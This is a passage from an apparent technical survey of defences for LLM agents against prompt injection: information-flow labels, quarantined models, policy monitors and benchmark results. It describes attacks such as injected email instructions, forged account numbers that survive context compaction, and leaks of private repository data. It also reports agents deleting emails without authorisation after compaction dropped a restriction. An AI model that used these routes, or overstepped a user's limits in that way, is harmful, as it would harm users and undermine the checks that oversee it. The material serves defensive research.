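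Even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data, the agent would still need to decide which instructions in the data to follow. If the user asks the mail assistant to deal with unanswered mail, it has to act on some of the requests in that mail. Tool documentation is also meant to change what an agent does. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare following such instructions to a program loading new code while it runs. Browsers do this constantly, but they track which site each script came from and restrict what it can access. Agents usually have no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no firm limit on what it can make them do.

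Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested in *No More, No Less* whether agents can follow the right instructions and ignore the rest. They adapted 89 tasks for agents that work in a terminal. In each, they moved a necessary detail from the user's request to somewhere the agent would probably look, such as a code comment. They put an irrelevant instruction beside it, such as one to save the system's version number to a file. An agent's score was the rate at which it solved the task after seeing the detail, multiplied by the rate at which it ignored the irrelevant instruction. GPT-5.5 scored 23% (85% × 27%) and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72% (77% × 94%).

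The irrelevant instructions were harmless, so these scores do not measure resistance to attack. But the researchers also tested six defences against prompt injection, and the results show how much useful work a ban would prevent. On GPT-5.4 mini, a defence that rewrites tool output cut the rate of following the irrelevant instruction from 65% to 3%. It also cut the share of tasks solved from 36% to 1%, because it removed the necessary detail too. Older tests could miss this loss. *AgentDyn* (Li and Wen, 2026) criticises existing security benchmarks for lacking helpful third-party instructions. When a benchmark has none, ignoring every third-party instruction does not reduce the share of tasks solved.

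Some attacks would work even under a ban. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the agent finds an attacker's guide, it installs the attacker's software because the user told it to follow the guide.

### Labels that only tighten

Denning's rule gives a result the join of the labels of its inputs, and in an ordinary program the code shows which inputs those are. A language model has no such code to inspect. As Kim and colleagues explain, every token in the context can contribute to the output, and measuring how much each one contributed usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. The safe assumption is that the output depends on everything the model has read. If Lₖ is the label of the context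 after step k, and the agent reads an item labelled ℓₖ at that step, then

Lₖ = Lₖ₋₁ ⊔ ℓₖ

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send the manager a project update. The policy lets the assistant send messages only to people who may read everything in the context.

| Step | Who may read the new item | Who may read the assistant's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the user's request | User, manager, colleague, client | User, manager, colleague, client |
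| 2. Open the project plan | User, manager, colleague | User, manager, colleague |
| 3. Open an email from the client | User, manager, client | User, manager |
| 4. Open a colleague's note about sick leave | User, colleague | User |
| 5. Send the update to the manager | No new item | The monitor refuses |

The search returned the note because it mentioned the project, but the update doesn't use the note. After step 4, the assistant cannot write to anyone except the user. Reading more mail can't lift this restriction, because an intersection never adds a name. The client's email is also untrusted, so a policy that allowed sending only from a trusted context would have stopped the assistant after step 3. Starting again with an empty context would reset the label but lose the work.

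This is label explosion. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) studied how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce it. The study simulated groups of agents sharing a task, without running any language model. Some tool calls introduced a sensitive label, and each agent kept every label it encountered. The study measured the share of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran while the agent carried it.

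Direct links between agents reduced the loss, because a message relayed through a third agent also passes its label to that agent. Across nine network layouts, the correlation between the density of links and the loss was −0.96. Using more agents also reduced the loss, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them. But more links mean more channels to monitor, and some loss remained even when every pair of agents that needed to communicate had a direct link. Some loss was inevitable because the simulation had no way to remove a label. A call that runs under a sensitive label may also still succeed. The result is best read as a limit on what rearranging agents can achieve without declassification.

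Smaller labelled units would help too, but it isn't obvious where to divide the text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that token boundaries do not show which passages should share a label. Whole messages are a practical choice, though an email from the manager may quote one from a stranger. Researchers are trying to compute narrower labels by estimating which inputs influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels on one agent, with misses in 3.9% of episodes.

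### A policy that changes with the task

An Android app does a fixed set of things. Its developer can list the permissions it needs, the user can review them at installation, and an analyst can check the code to see why the app needs each one. An agent has no fixed job to analyse. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should only be able to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context already contains text from the page, which strangers may have written. Clearing the context before writing the new policy is safe but discards everything the agent has learned.

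Keeping the first policy is also safe, but it makes the agent much less useful. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* using Progent, a system in which a model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls and ordinary code enforces the list. In sessions with two requests and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions under a policy fixed at the first request, and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

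Someone, or some program, then has to translate ordinary language into formal rules. Let N be the user's instructions and P the formal policy. A correct translation would satisfy, for every action a and every state s the system can reach,

N permits a in s ⇔ P permits a in s

Nobody can directly check whether N and P agree, because N is ambiguous. For example, "Send this to the team" leaves unclear whether a contractor on the team's mailing list should receive it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that any automatic test for agreement will itself be probabilistic.

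Translation of written requirements into formal rules has improved. The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses language models to draft and criticise rules in Cedar, a formal policy language. On a medical benchmark, its policies covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules did. A formal check can establish that such a policy has certain properties, but not that its author wanted those properties. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or add a rule that the original text doesn't support. The paper therefore checks for requirements without rules and rules without requirements.

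*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that the main challenge was interpreting and validating the ordinary-language input, rather than writing the code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, ranks turning a user's goal into enforceable limits among the hardest problems in the field. It suggests, among other things, showing the user a readable version of the proposed limits to approve or narrow, which takes the user's time and attention. Users could write the formal rules themselves, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) judges the existing policy languages unusable for them. Users also might not know what rules to write for long tasks, because the necessary steps become clear only as the agent works.

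### From "do not share" to a shell command

Even a clear and correct policy has to refer to something the monitor can recognise. An operating system's policy covers a fixed list of system calls. An agent can write its own commands, combine tools in new ways and visit any web address, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance. This makes the semantic gap wider than for ordinary programs.

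The mail assistant could break the rule "do not share sensitive data" by sending a message, inviting a guest to a calendar event that has notes attached, or changing who can open a document. The software implements these as unrelated functions. The same shell command to copy a file into a folder may also share nothing on one computer but publish the file on another, where the folder feeds a public website. The monitor therefore needs to know how the computer is set up as well as the text of the command.

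"Sensitive" is even harder to define. A colleague's medical details may be appropriate in a message to the company doctor but not in one to the manager. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the meaning of such words depends on context in ways that formal policy languages can't express. Labels can replace the word, but someone must first decide which mail should carry which label.

The gap is clearest in agents that operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes. A click at a given point on the screen may open a message or delete it, so a policy about clicks would make little sense. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the requests the browser sends to the website, using information from the site's developers. The right level for a monitor therefore varies with the tool, and a policy written at too high a level may give the monitor nothing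 concrete to enforce.

### A model as the monitor

A second language model could read each proposed action and decide whether it fits the user's request. It could interpret words such as "sensitive", and nobody would have to write formal rules. But its decisions are unpredictable, unlike those of a classical monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to building memory protection on a processor whose no-execute mark works only with some probability. If a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for one of the 1% it allows.

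Cryptography also accepts a small chance of failure, but that chance is tiny for any attacker with realistic computing power, whatever inputs they choose, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. A score of 99% on a test set doesn't guarantee a low failure rate against an attacker who chooses the inputs.

The best reply is that a model can catch things nobody has written a rule for. AlignmentCheck, a deployed monitor that uses a model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request, flagged an attacker's bank transfer in 38 of 40 cases tested by Fei and colleagues. In tests by Mavali and colleagues, another such defence, Task Shield, cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed irrelevant instructions from 65% to 7%, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 36% to 33%. None of the other five defences balanced these two measures so well. But Task Shield did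 not achieve this with two other models. It relies on the defended model to judge relevance, so it works only if that model is a good judge.

*ActGov* (2026) combines the two approaches. A model sorts the situation into predefined categories, and fixed rules then make the decision. A deceived model may still choose the wrong category, and the rules will then give the wrong answer. But the model cannot create a new permission, and engineers can verify the rules separately. This is a sensible way to use a model's judgement, although the model's classification is still not guaranteed to be correct.

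### What summaries lose

Labels and permissions protect data only while they stay attached to it. An operating system can store a label alongside a file and prevent programs from removing the label. Agents, however, often rewrite their own records. When the context window fills up, the software replaces the conversation with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. The summary is new text and may not preserve who said what or which limits the user set.

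Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this on an inbox. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to delete none until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had dropped the restriction. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so losing the restriction was not the only cause.

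Nobody attacked the agent in this experiment. In wider tests, the summarising methods kept an average of 17% of such restrictions. Storing the restrictions separately and adding them back after each summary preserved more than 90%. Ordinary performance tests may not reveal the problem, because an agent can finish its task well even after losing the instruction to ask first. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that for two models with very long context windows, changing how early compaction happened made no meaningful difference to task scores.

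An attacker can exploit compaction too, as Fei and colleagues showed with Progent, which uses the latest user message to decide what to permit. When Claude Code and Codex compact a conversation, they add the summary to the context as a user message, and they did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. If Progent reads that message, it treats a model's summary of text from the user, the documents and the attacker as the user's request.

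To isolate the effect of position, the researchers placed summaries either in the user's position or in a tool result. Summaries in the user's position led Progent to grant new permissions in 21 of 30 cases, and in 16 of those 30 the new policy named the attacker's account or address. Summaries in a tool result changed nothing in 28 cases.

In a further experiment, the user gave the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which stated a different account number but contained no instruction. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Recent OpenAI models wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o or GPT-5.5 wrote the policies.

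| Source of the policy | Policies that allowed payment to the attacker's account |
|---|---|
| Summary, with GPT-4o writing the policy | 290 of 320 (91%) |
| Summary, with GPT-5.5 writing the policy | 59% |
| User's own words, with either model | None |

An agent working under the summary-based policies made the payment in 33 of 80 runs. These models were good at spotting injected instructions. In a separate test, they marked the instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But they rarely marked a plain account number, because it looks like any other account number.

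The researchers prove that this limitation applies to any system that sees only text. Let p_L be the probability that the policy allows payment to the account in a notice the real landlord wrote, and p_A the probability when an attacker wrote it. Let P_L and P_A be the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The proof relies on the system responding to a given text in the same way whoever wrote it, so its behaviour can differ only as much as the two distributions do. If the forged notice is a perfect imitation, the system must accept it as often as a real one. Information about who wrote the text can overcome this limit, but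 a better summariser can't.

The study's defence therefore stores each user message with a cryptographic tag when it arrives, and gives Progent those messages unchanged. The agent still works from the summary. In 40 attacked sessions with the summary in the user's position, the defence reduced successful attacks from 7 to 0 and raised completed tasks from 9 to 13. When the summary was also moved to a tool result, the agent completed 19 tasks, compared with 27 without compaction, and again no attacks succeeded. The defence can't help when the user leaves a choice to a document, such as by asking the agent to pay whatever account a notice lists.

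The attack combines two of the obstacles. Progent normally writes its policy once per session, which keeps later summaries from influencing the policy, but the researchers changed this because a fixed policy blocked too much work. The defence has so far run only on replayed sessions, not inside a commercial agent.

Monitors that use a model have the same weakness. After compaction, AlignmentCheck allowed the attacker's transfer in 42 of 180 cases when the summary still contained the account number, and in 8 of 162 when it did not. Codex's reviewing model, Guardian, has treated summaries as the assistant's words since October 2026. When the researchers altered a saved summary to say that the user wanted the payment, the version of Guardian from before this change approved 5 of 33 payments, and the new version approved none.

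Long-term memories, like the ones ChatGPT saves about its users, have a similar weakness. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that memory software can rewrite a casual, hedged remark as a definite fact. Agents then acted on the confident wording, regardless of the source given in the memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes memories that keep a claim but lose the limits on its use. For example, a third party's report that the user lives in Seattle becomes "The user lives in Seattle", and the agent later changes the user's profile because of it. Even if the claim is true, the third party had no authority to change the profile.

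This loss of limits occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory method and model that Zhan and colleagues tested, and the exception had stored none of the relevant claims. On average, it affected 17.8% of the claims that should not have authorised an action. Storing a label with each memory reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero in a full test, and the number of legitimate tasks completed barely changed. The software derived each label from the role of the message behind the memory, so the roles must be correct. If a compaction summary is stored as a user message, a stranger's claim in it could gain the user's authority.

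## How can information flow be tracked around a language model?

The software around a language model can carry labels even though the model itself does not. It assembles every prompt and receives every tool call, so it can label incoming data, work out a label for the model's output, and check that label before running a tool. Fides, a research system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, works this way. It also hides untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions, which slows label explosion.

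### Labels and policies in Fides

Each message in a Fides agent has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The developer's instructions and the user's request normally start out trusted and public. Tools label the data they return, either as a whole or field by field. Labeling by field lets an email's arrival time count as trusted while its subject and body count as untrusted.

A tool's result gets the join of the labels of everything that could have influenced it:

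label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ label(data the tool reads)

Fides also keeps a context label, the join of the labels of everything the model has read, and attaches it to every tool call the model requests. Before a call runs, the reference monitor checks it against one or both of these policies:

- The trusted-action policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
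- The permitted-flow policy allows a tool to send data out only if every recipient may already read that data. If R is the set of recipients and a is the data, this means R ⊆ readers(a).

The permitted-flow policy alone ensures only that private data goes to people who could already have read it. A stranger's email can still steer the assistant. The trusted-action policy alone amounts to robust declassification, in which untrusted data cannot influence a release. Requiring both policies for a tool gives the strongest protection but also causes the most refusals.

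With nothing but these rules, the mail assistant cannot send the manager a summary, because strangers' emails make its context untrusted.

### Hiding text from the main model

Fides gets round this by showing the main model, the one that chooses the actions, only some of what the tools return. It compares the label of each returned item v with the context label L:

show v if label(v) → L

otherwise store v in a variable

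The main model then receives the variable's name instead of the text. It can pass that name to another tool, and the software substitutes the stored text and its label just before the tool runs. The context label stays the same because the model never read the text. For example, if the user asks the assistant to forward the three newest emails to a colleague, the main model can arrange this without reading them.

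The decision to make a call and the data passed to it now have separate labels, so policies can be more precise. The policy for a messaging tool can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message body.

A model must read the emails to summarise them. Fides gives this job to a quarantined model with no tools. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, in which one model uses tools and another reads untrusted text. Willison's version hides all untrusted content from the main model, while Fides hides only what would change the context label.

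CaMeL, another system from 2025, uses the same pattern more strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the main model turns the user's request into a program, and the quarantined model interprets tool results but cannot change the program. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's plan therefore cannot depend on tool results. A Fides agent, by contrast, can choose to open a variable and accept a more restrictive context label.

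The quarantined model's answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the context label and the labels of everything the quarantined model read. A summary of a stranger's email is therefore still untrusted. To limit what an attacker can pass on through an answer, the main model specifies the answer's form in advance, and the software prevents the quarantined model from producing anything else. Fides adds this form to the label and orders the forms by how much information they can hold:

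yes or no → choice from a list → free text

A yes-or-no answer holds at most one bit and a choice from n options at most log₂ n bits, but free text can hold a full set of instructions. A policy can therefore use a limited form of endorsement, accepting an action that depended on an untrusted "yes" but refusing one that depended on an untrusted paragraph.

### Adding a meeting to the calendar

One of the tasks that Costa and colleagues work through is to read the three newest emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, add it to the calendar. An agent without variables would read the emails, and the trusted-action policy would then block the calendar entry. Fides takes five steps:

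| Step | New data | Label of the new data | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| User makes the request | The request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 1. Read three emails | Text, in variable A | Untrusted, free text | Trusted |
| 2. Ask the quarantined model whether A contains a meeting request | Answer, in variable B | Untrusted, yes or no | Trusted |
| 3. Open B | The word "yes" | Untrusted, yes or no | Untrusted, through one yes-or-no answer |
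| 4. Ask the quarantined model for the meeting's details | Date, time and participants, in variable C | Untrusted, event details | As after step 3 |
| 5. Create the event from C | Calendar event | Untrusted | As after step 3 |

The monitor checks the call at step 5. Strictly speaking, the context is no longer trusted, because the main model has seen one word that a stranger could have influenced. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy to allow such calls, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

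Suppose one of the emails tells the assistant to forward the mailbox to an outsider. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and it has no tool for sending mail. The attacker can still make that model answer "yes" and supply false details, which would put a bogus meeting in the calendar. A policy that also required trusted details would prevent this, but it would reject genuine meeting requests from the same inbox too.

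The confidentiality labels can also cause a refusal. The quarantined model read all three emails, so the event details are labeled as readable only by people who can read all three. If three unrelated people wrote the emails, the user is the only such person, and the permitted-flow policy would not let the assistant invite anyone else.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contain. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, and so is summarising them if the quarantined model counts as a tool. The calendar task is data-dependent, but one bit is enough to choose the next step. A request such as "do what this email asks" can't be reduced to a short list of possible answers, so the main model has to read the text, and its context becomes untrusted.

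### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They planted instructions in tool results and assumed that the attacker knew which tools the agent had. With the policies off, the attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent running GPT-4o and 21 times against Fides, whose main model could still open variables. With the policies on, it never succeeded against either agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against Fides, but the researchers inspected them and found no real injection.

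Since the policies stopped every attack on the basic agent too, the benefit of hiding text has to show up in the number of tasks completed. These are averages over the four environments, without attacks:

| Agent | GPT-4o, policies off | GPT-4o, policies on | o1, policies off | o1, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| Fides | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

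Under the same policies, Fides's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. With the policies off, Fides's extra mechanisms lowered the completion rate by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to consult the quarantined model. Travel tasks were an exception to the gains under the policies, as the basic agent with GPT-4o completed 73% of them and Fides 41%. Most travel tools may run in an untrusted context, so hiding text brought no benefit.

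A better model should make fewer mistakes with variables, as the results for o1 suggest, but it can't avoid the refusals that the policy is designed to produce. These refusals accounted for most of the failures with GPT-4o. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

The perfect security score covers attacks that try to redirect the agent. In this test, the trusted-action policy checked only the decision to call a tool, not the labels of the arguments. If a user asked such an agent to pay an invoice, it could send the money to an attacker's account number taken from a variable, because the decision to pay came from the user. The policies also do not stop an injection that only changes wording, such as one that adds praise for a particular hotel to a summary. That text keeps its untrusted label, so the software could flag it for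 the user. The tested version also left out the fixed answer forms and hid text based only on integrity.

### Should approvals count as a cost?

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on Fides, report that defences such as Fides and CaMeL reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it counts every task the undefended agent finishes, as if someone had approved all its actions, while the defended agent gets no approvals. Many products ask the user before taking consequential actions. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's code editor runs read-only tools by itself but asks before using others.

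Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose two measures of autonomy. Let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of tool calls in that run that the policy does not allow automatically and a person would have to approve. For n tasks,

HITL load = the sum of v(τᵢ) over the completed tasks

TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and completes eight: five with no approvals, two with one each, and one with four. Its HITL load is 6, its TCR@0 is 50%, its TCR@1 is 70% and its TCR@4 is 80%. TCR@∞, which sets no limit on approvals, is the ordinary completion rate. Earlier papers had compared the TCR@0 of defended agents with the TCR@∞ of undefended ones.

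The same paper introduces Prudentia, an agent built on Fides and designed to need fewer approvals. Its main model sees the current labels and each tool's policy, and before it opens a variable it has to explain why and list the calls it expects to make next. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the contents of a variable. If an email contains ten jobs that each need a consequential call, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Prudentia has no equivalent for declassification, because whether to release private data depends on the particular call.

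On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the agents compared as follows:

| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asking before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with labels and policies | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Adding labels to the basic agent removed about a third of the approvals without lowering the completion rate. Prudentia's advantage over Fides depended on the model. With o3-mini, Prudentia needed only slightly fewer approvals than Fides but finished more tasks without any. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

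WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents, uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia also needed no approvals, while the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 per task. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent in every combination of site and model. With o3-mini on Reddit, the completion rate rose from 25.0% to 58.3% because the hidden instructions no longer distracted the main model. But WASP has only two ordinary tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and these are the easiest kind for an agent that hides text because neither requires reading what strangers wrote.

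Counting approvals is a convincing measure for products that would otherwise ask before every consequential action. People who let an agent run without confirmations save no approvals by switching to Fides, so for them the lost tasks are a real drawback. The measures also give all approvals equal weight, although a user endorsing an email must judge everything in it, and a mistake allows every later action that depends on it, while wrongly approving a call allows only that call. The experiments assumed that people would approve harmless calls and stop attacks. Approvals can also catch a model's own mistakes, which a label check may let through, so labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attackers.

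### Prototypes from Microsoft and GitHub

In 2026 the two companies added labels to real coding tools. Microsoft's example is an attack that researchers had demonstrated on agents connected to GitHub. A stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. A developer's agent, which can read both repositories, handles the issue and posts the private information in a public comment.

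The prototype labels everything from public repositories as untrusted and public, and everything from private repositories as trusted and private. Once the agent has read the issue and the private files, its context has the label

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

The policy forbids an agent with this label from posting in public. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never gets this label, so it can finish without asking.

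Three pieces of software now have some support for this:

- GitHub's MCP server gives agents access to repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It can attach one label to each result.
- GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, keeps a context label and checks calls against built-in policies. The feature is experimental and off by default.
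- Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes variables and a quarantined model. When a call violates a policy, it either blocks the call or asks the user.

Copilot CLI still enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. A tool without a policy may let an agent bypass the check, so the information-flow guarantee also depends on complete mediation. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for other MCP servers, but for each tool a developer must describe the structure of the results, write a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and choose or write a policy.

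Microsoft suggests using declarations that MCP tools can already include, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it contacts the outside world. Software could treat results from tools that contact the outside world as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. This would save a lot of work, but a malicious server could make false declarations about its tools.

### Agents that remember earlier results

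Fides protects the handling of a single request, but an agent may save data during one request and act on it in a later one, as with the invoice that contains an attacker's account number. Girrens and Wang designed SPA for such agents. For each request, the main model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan is written in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, ask the quarantined model, display something, branch, or loop.

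A checker then works out the label of every value in the plan. Like Fenton's Data Mark Machine, it also labels the plan's current position, so it catches an action that depends on untrusted data only through a branch. If any tool call would violate a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. The model cannot try again, because an attacker could benefit if the model kept revising an unsafe plan until one version passed.

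SPA saves each result with its label and a description of its contents. When the main model plans a later request, it sees the description but not the contents. On Tuesday it can see that the invoice's payment details are available and write a plan that uses them. The account number is still labeled untrusted, so the plan fails the check if the payment tool requires trusted arguments, whereas the tested Fides policy would have missed the problem.

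Checking arguments this strictly has drawbacks. Girrens and Wang ran SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits each task into several requests.

| Benchmark | Labels | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

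Planning in advance stopped nearly all the attacks without labels. Going by these figures alone, adding labels on AgentDojo stopped the last 0.4% of attacks but lowered task completion by 24 points. The figures probably understate the value of labels, because the attacks mostly planted instructions, and labels matter most when a correct plan picks up a false value. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the test barely covered delayed attacks.

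With labels enabled, the checker rejected about 53% of the AgentDojo runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Many legitimate tasks have to do this. Setting separate trust requirements for each argument would help, since a payment tool needs a trusted account number but could accept an untrusted description of the payment. The user could also endorse particular values as trusted.

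### Tools without labels

Fides and SPA require labels for how secret and how trustworthy each tool's results are, but most existing tools don't provide them. Treating every unlabelled result as secret and untrusted would block much of the agent's work, while treating it as public and trusted would remove the protection the labels are meant to provide. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third label, "Unknown", which postpones the decision.

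An APPA agent can read and work with unlabelled data while the monitor tracks which sources still need labels. Suppose the mail assistant reads a document through an unlabelled tool and then tries to send a summary to the manager. The monitor doesn't need to know who may read the document until the assistant tries to send the summary. It then runs a procedure that the deployer has registered, which might use a classifier. The deployer also limits how permissive the label can be, so a faulty classifier cannot cause a confidential document to be labelled public. If no procedure applies, the monitor blocks the call.

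Before running a call, APPA also works out what label it would produce. One tool in its tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single call. A monitor that checked only the current context would approve the call and detect the ledger's data after the email had been sent.

When APPA blocks a call, it looks for permitted ways to continue. The agent might complete a missing earlier step, get approval for that exact call, or remove confidential details with an approved tool. The agent can also have a temporary copy of itself read an untrusted page. The copy returns an answer in a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level from a list, and the software discards everything else the copy read and wrote. An attacker can still make the copy return the wrong severity, so the deployer has to decide whether to treat the answer as trusted.

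Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three recent models on two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, the benchmark and the instructions. The completion rate was due in large part to the ways APPA lets agents continue after a block. On a benchmark of long office tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without temporary copies, and 35.0% without the monitor's suggested remedies.

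The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests. The researchers also compared APPA with two Fides configurations that they had set up themselves. Both configurations let some attacks through, but they lacked rules that the office tasks needed, such as limits on exact recipients and on the order of steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of what Fides could do with equivalent policies.

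### Labels based on measured influence

Fides, SPA and APPA give a model's output the labels of everything the model has read, including documents it did not use. *Sightline* tries to measure which inputs influenced the output by examining attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to produce new ones.

The researchers prove that, for standard models, a small change to an input can affect the output only through the attention that later tokens pay to it. But models pay at least a little attention to everything, and an input that receives very little can still decide the answer, so attention can't be used to prove that an input had no effect. Sightline instead trains a classifier on recorded model calls in which three other language models have marked the inputs that the output used. It then sets the threshold for dropping a label so that, on average, it misses no more than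 a chosen share of true influences.

The measurement takes only 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call on the four models tested, and an open model can analyse calls made by a closed one. In the agent test where the number of unnecessary labels halved, the researchers also applied a trusted-action policy like that of Fides to the narrower labels. The policy blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

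The potential gain is larger when a model reads more material that it doesn't use. In calls collected from ordinary programs, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so the full join was usually right. The potential gain is probably larger for agents that keep every search result in the context window.

Costa and colleagues describe an older method that does not require trusting the estimate. It finds a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar response, then runs the model again on only those messages. The new response cannot copy anything from the messages left out, although the choice of messages may itself reveal something. The method requires additional runs of the model.

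### When a label is wrong

Users are less likely to notice a label that is too permissive than one that is too strict, and one overly permissive label can disable both the hiding of untrusted text and the trusted-action check. Suppose the mail software wrongly marks a stranger's email as trusted. Fides then shows the text to the main model because the email's label does not exceed the context's label. The context remains trusted, so the trusted-action policy allows any action the email leads the model to take. The permitted-flow policy could still keep private data from reaching the attacker, but it would not stop a payment.

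Some labeling errors are safe. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues assumed that only an email's sender and recipients were permitted to read it, although someone may since have shared it more widely. GitHub's labels are riskier because they mark everything in a private repository as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private issue, the customer's text becomes trusted too. Costa and colleagues mention that a document could be marked as trusted once a prompt-injection classifier has cleared it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. Any attack the classifier missed would enter the context as trusted text.

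If Sightline wrongly concludes that a stranger's email did not affect a payment, the payment loses its untrusted label and passes the check. The limit on such misses is an average, and it holds only if future calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker has good reason to write text that makes the calls differ. It would be safer to use the narrower labels only for actions that are easy to undo, and to keep the full join for payments and outgoing mail.

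## How can every action of an agent be checked?

A label on a stranger's email doesn't help if the agent can act on that email through a route that no monitor covers, so much depends on where the monitor is placed. A developer can put it at the tool-dispatch layer, where the agent's software carries out tool calls; at a gateway between the agent and the services it uses; at the operating system's call interface; or at the point where traffic leaves for the internet.

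### One script, four monitors

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder of reports. The agent reads a file that contains a hostile instruction, then writes and runs a short script. The script sorts the reports, but because of that instruction it also reads a secret key and uploads it to a stranger's server.

A monitor at the tool-dispatch layer receives two calls, one to write a script and one to run it. The second call contains little more than the script's name, and the key appears in neither. The monitor could inspect the script's text during the first call, but it couldn't reliably predict what the script will do, because the script might load other code or behave differently depending on which files it finds.

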